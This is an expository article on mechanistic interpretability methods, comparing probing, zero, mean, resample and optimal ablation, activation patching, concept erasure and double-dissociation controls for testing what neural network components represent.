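# Ablation, patching and retraining as tests of what a neural network component represents

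## What it takes for a component to represent a concept

Researchers often report that some part of an artificial neural network represents a concept, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the state of a game board. The strongest common evidence for such a report comes from interfering with the network. A researcher removes the part (ablation), replaces its state with the state it had on a different input (activation patching), or retrains the network without it, and then measures how the network's behaviour changes. Biologists similarly knock out a gene or silence a brain area to learn what it contributes. Much of the field of mechanistic interpretability studies trained networks in this way.

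What these tests can establish depends on what "represents" means. In the loose sense common in everyday machine learning, any internal state of a network is a representation of the input. The claim that a particular component represents grammatical number uses a stricter sense and is much stronger.

### Networks, components and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, using weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The activations of a part of the network are the values it produces on a given input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to that list, and later layers compute from the total.

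Attention heads move information from one token to another. As Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, a head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of other tokens to give each of those tokens a weight, then adds up their values in proportion to the weights. The position where a verb is due can then receive information from the verb's subject several words back.

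Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can single out for a test. It can be a neuron (a unit that produces one number), an attention head, a whole layer, or a direction or subspace, meaning some combination of the numbers in a layer. Calling a component a "module" makes the stronger claim that it has a function of its own.

Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". The fact that "keys" is plural must affect the model's computation somewhere, and a researcher suspects that one component in a middle layer carries this information. The usual first step is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the component's activation and returns a probability for each label, here singular and plural. The researcher records the activation on many sentences, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe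 is nearly always right, does the component represent grammatical number?

### Three criteria, one of them in dispute

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for answering such a question. Harding divides the network into an upstream system, which turns an input *s* into the component's activation *h*(*s*), and a downstream system, which turns that activation into the output. The component represents a property when:

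- its activations carry information about the property (information);
- the network uses that information to perform its task (use);
- the activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property on some input (misrepresentation).

Harding offers these as building blocks that rival theories of representation can share, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

Mutual information measures how much information one variable carries about another. It is defined as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If half the nouns are plural, the uncertainty about a noun's number is one bit. An activation that always shows whether the noun is singular or plural carries that full bit, and one unrelated to number carries zero. Carrying information about a concept is a very easy standard to meet.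 In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and effects represent their causes as much as causes represent their effects. The standard also doesn't allow a representation to be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for an object on the right, although their visual system carries just as much information about the object as before.

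The requirement that the system use the information is harder to satisfy, because information can be present in a form that the rest of the system cannot exploit. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. Its output contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain needs several more stages of processing before anything can act on it. Information in a convenient form may also go unused.

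The misrepresentation criterion is meant to determine what a component represents. Suppose a component responds to plural nouns and also to the singular noun "lens". It might represent plurals and be wrong about "lens", or it might correctly represent words that end in *s*. Correlations alone cannot decide between the two. Philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) holds that any theory of representation has to solve it. For Harding, the criterion also matters for explaining why models fail, because "the model took this noun for a plural" is an explanation only if the component can be wrong.

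Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion and sets four conditions, none of which concerns error. An internal state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal part in that behaviour. He argues that a representation explains neither success nor failure by itself. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways can navigate with a map that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else.

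The maps show that accuracy and success don't always go together. They are a weaker objection to Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The second map is wrong about the side streets, and it is hard to say so without some notion of misrepresentation. Yetman's objection that Harding ties representation to a particular task is stronger. A component that represents grammatical number should help explain verb agreement, pronoun choice and whatever else depends on number. On Yetman's account, a component that matters in only one sentence template is a weak candidate, even if it passes every test within that template.

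The two accounts agree on the information criterion and mostly agree on use. A probe provides evidence only about information. To test use, a researcher has to change the activation and watch the output. Harding's test for use is an ablation that removes what the component carries about number and leaves the rest of the activation alone, a technique also known as concept erasure. To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes finding cases where the component carries the wrong number, rewriting the activation so that it carries the right one, and checking whether the model's performance improves. Patching can help test both use and misrepresentation because it inserts a specific alternative value. Retraining tests whether a network can learn the task without the component, while the criteria concern the network that already exists.

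A change in the output is not enough to show that the network uses the information in a component. Yetman imagines someone soaking up spilled milk with a map of Toronto, where the map's information about streets is irrelevant. If a component represents grammatical number, then changing its state from plural to singular should turn "are" into "is". If the model starts producing gibberish instead, the researcher has learned that the component matters, but very little about what it represents. Millière and Buckner add that the change in output should not be explainable as the result of pushing the network into a state unlike anything in its training.

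### Why decoding is not use

Millière and Buckner compare a probe to an apparatus that watches a pond. If someone threw block letters that spell a word into the water, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

A network small enough to check by hand makes the same point exactly. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe one that adds three digits *i*, *j* and *k*. It has three hidden neurons, whose values are

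- h₁ = i + j
- h₂ = i + j + k
- h₃ = k

and its output is 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃. On the input (1, 2, 3) the hidden values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on h₁ recovers *i* + *j* perfectly. It would be natural to infer that the network first adds two digits and then adds the third, as a person might. But the output weight on h₁ is zero. A researcher could set h₁ to a million and the answer would still be 6.

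Geiger and colleagues chose those weights to make a point. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a similar gap in networks that learned their task from data. The task is to extract a digit: given a number N, a base B and a position D, report the digit at that position of N in base B. For N = 255 and B = 16 the answer is 15 at position 0, 15 again at position 1, and 00 at position 2, which lies beyond the end of the number. A formula gives the answer:

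y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

One way to find digit D of a number N in base B, counting from zero on the right, is to raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, drop the fraction, and take the remainder on division by B. A network that followed these steps would have to hold the intermediate results somewhere. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random starting points. The networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base kept out of training.

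The probes seemed to confirm the step-by-step account. At the token that holds D, a linear probe recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 (the share of variation the probe accounts for, at most 1) and the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. A linear model using the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so the network had made these quantities much easier to decode. But probes could also decode the intermediate results to a substantial degree from untrained copies of the networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training. Much of a high probe score may therefore come from the design of the network and the layout of the data.

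Darade and Thorat then tested whether the positions that produce the answer use what the probes had found at the D token. They first blocked attention from the answer positions to that token. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% with layers 4 to 9 blocked, but fell to 91.04% with layers 2 to 9 blocked and to 35.06% when layer 1 was blocked as well. So the most important communication happens early, before the layer where the quotient is easiest to decode. This doesn't settle whether the answer positions use what the probes found, since a probe can find the quotient in early states too.

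Patching came closer to settling whether the quotient N/B^D travels from the D token to the answer positions and affects the answer. For each prompt, the researchers chose three donor prompts with different answers, one differing from the original only in N, one only in B and one only in D. At every layer, they replaced what the answer positions receive from the D token with what that token supplies on the donor prompt. If the quotient affected the answer through this route, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the output, but the networks gave their original answer in 100% of these cases. When the donor differed in D, they never gave the original answer, and gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. As far as the answer is concerned, the route therefore carries D rather than the quotient.

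A wider search supported the same conclusion. With only about a fifth of the candidate attention connections, the network still reached 93.40% accuracy, and N, B and D stayed mostly separate until they reached the answer positions. Darade and Thorat did not analyse what happens at those positions, and they say the network may still do structured arithmetic there. Their result rules out one route for the quotient, in a small network with a narrow task. Their title uses "represented" in the weak sense of carrying information. By Harding's standard, the quotient at the D token has so far passed the test for information but failed the test for use.

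### What an intervention adds

The notation for interventions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(h := v) means that we set the component *h* to the value *v*, regardless of what the input would have made it, and let the rest of the network run. The digit-adding network illustrates how this differs from observing that *h* happens to equal *v*.

Feed that network random digits from 0 to 9, each independent of the others. The useless neuron h₁ then has a correlation of about 0.82 with the output. On inputs where h₁ equals *v*, the average output is *v* + 4.5, because the third digit averages 4.5. Set h₁ to *v* by hand, and the average output is 13.5 for every *v*, the average of three random digits:

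E[y | h₁ = v] = v + 4.5, but E[y | do(h₁ := v)] = 13.5

For h₂, which does drive the output, the two quantities agree, and both equal *v*.

The correlation between h₁ and the output arises because the digits *i* and *j* affect both. A common cause like this is a confounder, and in a neural network the input is always a confounder, because every activation is a function of it. Replacing "key" with "keys" in a sentence changes the suspected number component and the verb, but it also changes components that respond to a final *s* or to the frequency of the word. Neither more data nor randomly chosen sentences will separate these components, since each sentence still sets all the activations at once. Well-chosen test words, such as "children" and "lens", break some of the links, but only the ones the researcher thought of. Setting *h* directly breaks the link between the input and *h*, so any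 resulting change in the output is caused by *h*.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability needs the language of causal inference. They use Pearl's scheme to sort claims about networks into three levels, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

An association claim about refusal is that the activations *h* in some layer help predict *y*, whether the model will refuse. Formally, p(y | h) differs from p(y). Such evidence supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. The same evidence would appear if an earlier layer carried some other concept that affected both *h* and the refusal.

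An intervention claim compares p(y | do(h := v)), the probability of refusal when the layer's activation h is set to v, with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the two differ, changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues stress that this does not make the layer *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might produce the same effect. They also stress that the result may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

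A counterfactual claim is about a single case. For example, if the model complied with a harmful request in a particular prompt, the claim might be that it would have refused if *h* had been different.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as mostly out of reach for current methods, because such claims require a model of what stays fixed when *h* changes. That seems too strict for some cases. A network that runs without randomness is already a complete model of itself, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered and observe the output. Geiger and colleagues make a related point when they call neural networks closed and controlled systems, in which the usual problem of unobserved causes does not arise. The difficulty returns when the question is about a concept. The answer to "What would the model have written if it had represented this noun as singular?"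 depends on which activation values count as representing a singular noun, which reruns alone cannot establish. Geiger and colleagues address this with the interchange intervention, a patch whose outcome the researcher compares with the prediction of an explicit algorithm.

### How far published claims outrun their evidence

Joshi and colleagues also checked how well the field keeps to these distinctions. They coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers for the level of evidence the method can supply and the level the wording suggests. Of the 185 claims with usable scores, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their method could support (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of the gaps were a single level, typically a patching result reported as "the circuit" for some behaviour. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two levels, as when a probing result is reported as "the model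 encodes X". Overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the papers.

The figure is less certain than it appears. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight, and seven models, including the same one with a fixed prompt, then recoded all the claims. Their agreement on the size of the gap was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on the wording of claims was also 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The share of claims coded as overstated ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, depending on the model.

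Much also depends on how a few verbs are classified. The coding rules put "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the same paper's closing checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. When Joshi and colleagues excluded the gaps that rested only on such conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47.0%. They present the result as a measure of how readers might interpret the wording and say that it should not count against the findings themselves.

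Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined whether papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect would establish the causal claim. They selected ten papers across four kinds of method, and one coder found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of them. Five papers treated a validation score, such as how much of a behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces, as if it established the causal claim, and three more did so in part. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were about ways in which such scores are misleading.

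In a second audit, two human coders reviewed 30 papers. They again found no sections dedicated to assumptions, and they found 19 to 26 papers that put a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how their disagreements are resolved. Their agreement was also weak. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a validation score. The coders worked from abstracts and basic publication details. An abstract could hardly contain a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 papers adds little, and the smaller audit, which searched the main texts, is better evidence that such sections are missing.

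Both papers argue for a reform, and neither audit used a random sample, so their percentages are poor estimates for the field as a whole. Lin and Liu's list of assumptions that usually go unstated is still useful. For studies that combine probing with ablation, they list three: that the concept sits in the part the researcher removes and is not spread through the network, that the removal takes out all of the concept, and that the change in behaviour reflects the loss of that concept and not of something else.

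## Ablation: removing a component and choosing what replaces it

A neural network cannot run with a missing value, so a researcher who removes a component has to replace its output with another value. The measured effect of the removal depends on that value, sometimes heavily.

Take an attention head that might carry the number of the noun in "The keys to the cabinet". To ablate it, the researcher:

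1. chooses the component, and the token positions at which to replace its activation;
2. chooses the replacement value;
3. chooses the inputs, for instance a thousand sentences that stop just before the verb;
4. chooses a metric, such as accuracy or loss (a penalty that grows as the network gives the right answer less probability);
5. runs the network on every input twice, once intact and once with the replacement, and compares the results.

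Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and M(x; do(h := v)) for its output when the component h has the value v. The measured importance of the component is then

Δ = E[L(M(x; do(h := v)))] − E[L(M(x))]

where L is the loss and E is the average over the inputs.

The loss can compare the ablated network's output with the right answer or with the intact network's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer the intact network's output. They imagine a model that works out a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. Measured against the right answers, the component that adds the noise has no importance, but anyone who wants to explain what the network does, including its mistakes, would want to count it.

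### Four replacement values

| Ablation | h(x) becomes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How does the network do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | E[h(x′)], the component's average over a set of inputs | How does it do if the component gives the same typical value every time? |
| Resample | h(x′), the activation on a random other input x′ | How does it do if the component's values are normal but have nothing to do with the current input? |
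| Optimal | a*, the constant that does the least damage | How well can the rest of the network do, at best, without information from the component? |

Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, define its constant as

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(x; do(h := a)), M(x))]

which is the value of *a* that keeps the outputs of the ablated network closest to those of the intact one.

All four methods aim to make the component's value independent of the input. Adding random noise to the activation, another common choice, only weakens the dependence. A mean can also leak information about the input. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, and if only one test sentence is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that sentence's own activation. Li and Janson pooled the late positions to avoid this.

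### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 1 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones, and the two are equally common. The rest of the network subtracts 2 and uses the result, *s*, as its score for "plural". It predicts "are" when *s* is positive and "is" when *s* is negative. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) when the noun is plural and ln(1 + e^s) when it is singular.

| Condition | Score for a singular noun | Score for a plural noun | Accuracy | Average loss | Increase |
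|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1 | +1 | 100% | 0.313 | |
| Zero ablation | −2 | −2 | 50% | 1.127 | 0.814 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0 | tie | 0.693 | 0.380 |
| Resample ablation | −1 or +1 | −1 or +1 | 50% | 0.813 | 0.500 |

Each ablation leaves the network's accuracy at chance, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But measured by the increase in loss, the component is more than twice as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

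This is because zero lies beyond 1, on the singular side, so the network treats every noun as even more singular than a real singular noun. The loss is 0.127 on singular nouns and 2.127 on plural ones. The mean, 2, is on the boundary and gives a score of zero. Because the example is symmetrical, 2 is also the optimal constant. Resampling supplies the right grammatical number half the time by chance, with a loss of 0.313, and the wrong one the other half, with a loss of 1.313.

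The choice of inputs matters just as much. If every noun in the test is singular, the component always outputs 1. Its mean and every resampled value are then also 1, so both methods give it an importance of zero. Zero ablation lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127, which makes the component look harmful.

### The case for resampling

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues in detail against zero and mean ablation. The argument depends on what "this component doesn't matter" should mean. If it meant that nothing uses the activation, a researcher could test it by inserting enormous numbers. The neuron h₁ in the digit-adding network would pass, but in practice such a test would wreck a model's behaviour. A more useful meaning is that the network may depend on the component's usual spread of values, but not on which value goes with which input. Resampling tests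 this directly, because it keeps the spread but breaks the connection between values and inputs.

Suppose, in a variation on the worked example, that a component's output h is 1 for British spelling and 3 for American spelling, and that a later layer multiplies the verb score by (h − 2)². Both values give a multiplier of 1, so spelling has no effect on the verb score. Resampling correctly leaves the score unchanged. Mean ablation changes the multiplier to 0, which wipes out the score, and zero ablation changes the multiplier to 4.

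Redwood Research also objects that zero and mean ablation can put the network into states it would not ordinarily reach, a problem that also affects patching. Its other objection is that they can shift measured performance in unpredictable directions, as zero ablation did with the singular nouns.

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from one component to a whole explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph of simple steps and states which part of the network performs each step. The algorithm works backwards from the output. If a component represents "plural" under the explanation, the algorithm replaces its activation with its activation on another random plural input. Parts that are irrelevant under the explanation receive activations from any random input. If the explanation is right, all these swaps together should leave the average loss unchanged.

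Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The group measured how much of the model's performance each explanation recovered, with 100% being the intact model's loss and 0% the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial explanations recovered 88% and 84%, and a more specific one that combined them recovered 72%. The group also studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Mary Smith" has appeared earlier and the text reaches "Mary" again, they favour "Smith". A simple explanation of these heads recovered only 35%, but one that allowed for several more routes of information recovered 86%.

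A false explanation can still score well under causal scrubbing. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a case with two input bits, where the right answer is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The model returns the first bit, but the false explanation is that it returns the second. Both the model and its scrubbed version have an average error of 0.5, so the false explanation gets a perfect score. The swaps make some answers better and others worse, and the changes cancel out. The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs, where the cancellation would be visible. Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

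Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, later wrote in a comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that its core contribution was negative results about interpretability, though he still thought it was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. One reason he gave for its low uptake was that "it makes your explanations look bad". Another commenter replied that people had used it with decent success on toy models.

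### Optimal ablation

Resampling also has a drawback. In the worked example, the network receives the wrong number half the time. Li and Janson divide the damage a replacement can do into deletion, which removes information the network needed, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes the network either treat one input as another or combine contradictory signals into a state that never occurred in training.

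They illustrate this with a model that has only two possible inputs and distinguishes them using a single component. If ablation removes the information about which input was given, the model's best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If ablation instead replaces the component's value with its value on the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the information improved the model's predictions.

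Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss, and is meant to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. No other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower loss, because a random replacement produces the average of the losses of many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Li and Janson find the constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss. The mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error, but most of a language model is far from linear.

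Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using a standard task called indirect object identification. The model has to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated the model's attention heads and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each token separately. For the median component, the loss increase under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling.

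Optimal ablation picks its constant to make the loss increase small, so a smaller increase alone is not evidence that it is a better measure. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is more informative. Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from a closely matched sentence with different names, which limits the contradictions between that value and the rest of the network. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation's, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

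Li and Janson also applied optimal ablation to circuits, small sets of components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. To test a circuit, a researcher ablates everything outside it. With 1,000 connections left in place, the best circuits under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

Researchers had worked out a circuit for this task by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because careful manual work should have found most of the important parts. Their reasoning depends on the manual circuit being nearly right.

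The method fits a separate constant for each removed component, so the researcher is in effect retuning the network while testing it. This problem grows with the number of components removed. Li and Janson accept that the retuning may bring out mechanisms that the intact model never used for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity.

### How much the replacement still matters

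Optimal ablation is not clearly the best replacement. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared circuits found using different replacements. On the GPT-2 version of the names task, the distance between the circuit and the full model was 0.03 for counterfactual ablation, 0.29 for mean ablation and 0.30 for optimal ablation, where 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues point out that this result is expected, because the benchmark uses counterfactual ablation to score circuits. They also fitted the constants separately from the search for the circuit, which takes less computation than the procedure Li and Janson recommend. Optimal ablation became too slow to run as the models got larger.

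In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits under three replacements and tested how well the circuits reproduced both the model's mistakes and its successes. The table shows their results for the manual circuit. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit retains.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Faithfulness | Share of the model's errors reproduced |
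|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 40.6% |
| Optimal | 0.906 | 10.0% |

This circuit scores lowest on faithfulness with resampling, but it also reproduces the model's errors best with that replacement. With optimal ablation, the circuit agrees with the model on nearly every prompt the model gets right but fails to reproduce nine in ten of its mistakes. It is therefore acceptable as an account of the model's correct answers, but not of its behavior as a whole.

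In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation scored 0.00 under mean ablation in two language models and 0.92 in a third. The replacement seems to matter more as researchers ablate a larger part of the network.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the choice of replacement changed the conclusion. Under resampling, circuits had a small but significant advantage in every model on the kind of input they came from. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model. Under zero ablation, it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. A researcher who used only resampling would have reported that the circuits were specialised.

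Repeating an ablation with a different replacement is therefore a useful precaution that takes little extra work. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, set circuits in five models to zero and compared the damage with that from ablating random components. They then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Their conclusions held, which makes them easier to trust than if they had used zero ablation alone.

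### Removing a concept instead of a part

A drop in performance supports only the claim that the component contributed to this behaviour, on these inputs, relative to this replacement. It does not show what information the component carries, since a detector of words ending in *s* could produce the same figures as the worked example. A component may also have contributed even if removing it causes no drop, because later parts of the network can make up for its loss.

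Concept erasure, the kind of ablation that Harding proposes as a test for use, tries to close the first of these gaps. The simplest version starts with a linear probe, which reads the concept from the activation along some direction *w*. The researcher then subtracts the part of the activation that lies along *w*:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The formula sets the activation's component along *w* to zero and leaves everything orthogonal to *w* unchanged. This is still an ablation with zero as the replacement value.

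Removing one direction rarely removes a concept entirely, because a new probe can often find it along another. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, and repeats with a new probe on what is left until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. A nonlinear classifier might still recover the concept afterwards.

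They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and erased six grammatical properties one at a time. As a control for each erasure, they removed the same number of random directions. Before erasure, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy, which was high because the input in this version of the test included the word to be predicted.

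| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest-label guess | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's role in the sentence) | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
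| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet erasing that information slightly improved BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. But when they repeated the test with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends.

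Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict the effect of erasure (rank correlation near zero, p = 0.871). This is weak evidence for a general rule, because six data points are too few to settle a correlation and the erasures differed so much in size. Erasing dependency labels removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at this layer. The more directions an erasure removed, the more accuracy fell. Measuring each effect against its random control instead of the intact model raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy to about 0.58, which is still not significant. Decodable information can go unused, as phrase boundaries show, but these data don't establish that decodability and use are unrelated.

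The random control also changes which property looks most important. Erasing dependency labels eliminated most of BERT's accuracy, but removing random directions did nearly as much harm. Erasing fine-grained part-of-speech labels lowered accuracy by 44 points more than its random control did. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back and retrained the later part of the model. This restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech, but accuracy for dependency labels recovered only to 73.8%, so erasing them had also removed other information.

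Two newer methods are more precise than the iterative procedure. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average activations of the classes. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes every linear correlation with the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both with the iterative procedure on three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than the iterative erasure, a result that would give no evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either of the newer methods.

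### Selective units in image networks

The gap between decoding and use also appears when researchers ablate whole units. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) studied four networks that classify photographs: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Many studies treat a unit as important for a class if it is selective, meaning it responds more to that class than to others.

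In one study, researchers sorted the units in each layer into 16 equal groups by two measures, selectivity for a given class and average activity over all images. They trained a probe on each group, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

The probes did best on the most selective groups, including units that responded more to other classes than to the target. But large falls in rank came mainly from groups that were both selective for the class and highly active. Setting the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer to zero lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, but for the junco, a small bird, no group in any layer caused a fall of more than 60 places. In MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, other groups mattered too.

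Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes indicate function only because the units they pick out partly overlap with those the network depends on. Their use of zero as the replacement value makes the result about highly active units harder to interpret. Highly active units are, by definition, the ones whose usual values lie furthest from zero, so zero ablation changes them the most. Some of their apparent importance may come from the size of that change and not from any information they carry about bookcases. Replacing each unit with its mean would remove this advantage and show whether the active groups still appear more important.

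## Control ablations and double dissociation: is the damage specific?

Suppose ablating a component lowers a language model's accuracy at choosing between "is" and "are" from 95% to 55%. The component may carry grammatical number, or it may help the model process text of any kind, in which case removing it would also impair the model's arithmetic and its recall of capital cities. A test of verb agreement alone can't distinguish these cases, so the researcher also has to measure what else the ablation damages and how much damage other ablations of the same size do.

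### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injury, have long faced the same problem. Bullinaria (2005) summarises their terms in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, and Tim Shallice discussed them in detail in 1988. A patient who performs far better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation. Two patients with opposite single dissociations form a double dissociation. Medler et al. (2005) give the classic example, in which Paul Broca's patients understood speech fairly normally but could not speak, while Carl Wernicke's could speak but understood little.

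A single dissociation is weak evidence that damage is specific, because some tasks are more demanding than others. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. The knee matters for walking too, but running puts more strain on it.

Even two opposite dissociations can come from a single system. If two tasks draw on one resource in different ways, mild damage could leave patient A with 60% on task 1 and 90% on task 2, while severe damage leaves patient B with 50% and 20%. A does worse on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the reverse, but the only difference between them is that B has lost more of the same resource. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out, A has to score higher than B on one task and B has to score higher than A on the other. As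 long as further damage never improves performance, a single resource can't produce that pattern, because the patient with more of it left would do at least as well on both tasks.

### A grid of components and tasks

A researcher can ablate many components of a neural network, one at a time, and test each damaged copy on many tasks to produce a grid of results. The invented numbers below are drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

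| Ablated | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Capital cities | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 40 | 33 | 2 | 1 |
| Component B | 3 | 2 | 35 | 2 |
| Component C | 38 | 37 | 36 | 41 |
| Random components, same number | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Removing A impairs verb agreement as much as removing C does, but removing C also impairs every other task. A and B form a double dissociation between verb agreement and capital cities. Removing A also impairs pronoun agreement, as expected if A represents grammatical number. Damage is therefore specific to a concept when it affects all the tasks that need the concept and few others.

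Comparing two components on the same task is safer than comparing one component's effects on two tasks. A 40-point drop in accuracy takes a model almost to chance on a task with two possible answers, but may leave it far above chance on a task with hundreds.

### Controls for an ablation

The most common control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) used BLiMP, a test with 67 kinds of sentence pair, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Across seven language models, ablating the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%.

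A random control can also overturn a claim. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), removing supposed grammar units from the attention and MLP blocks together lowered accuracy by about 3%, while removing random units lowered it by less than 1%. Removing supposed grammar units from the hidden states, the values that pass from layer to layer, also lowered accuracy, but removing random hidden-state units lowered it by almost the same amount. The drop was therefore no evidence that the chosen hidden-state units had anything to do with grammar.

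One or two random sets are too few. Even if the chosen components were no different from random ones, there would be a one in four chance that ablating them did more damage than ablating any of three random sets. With 19 random sets, the chance falls to one in twenty. Consistent results across several models can make up for having few random sets in each.

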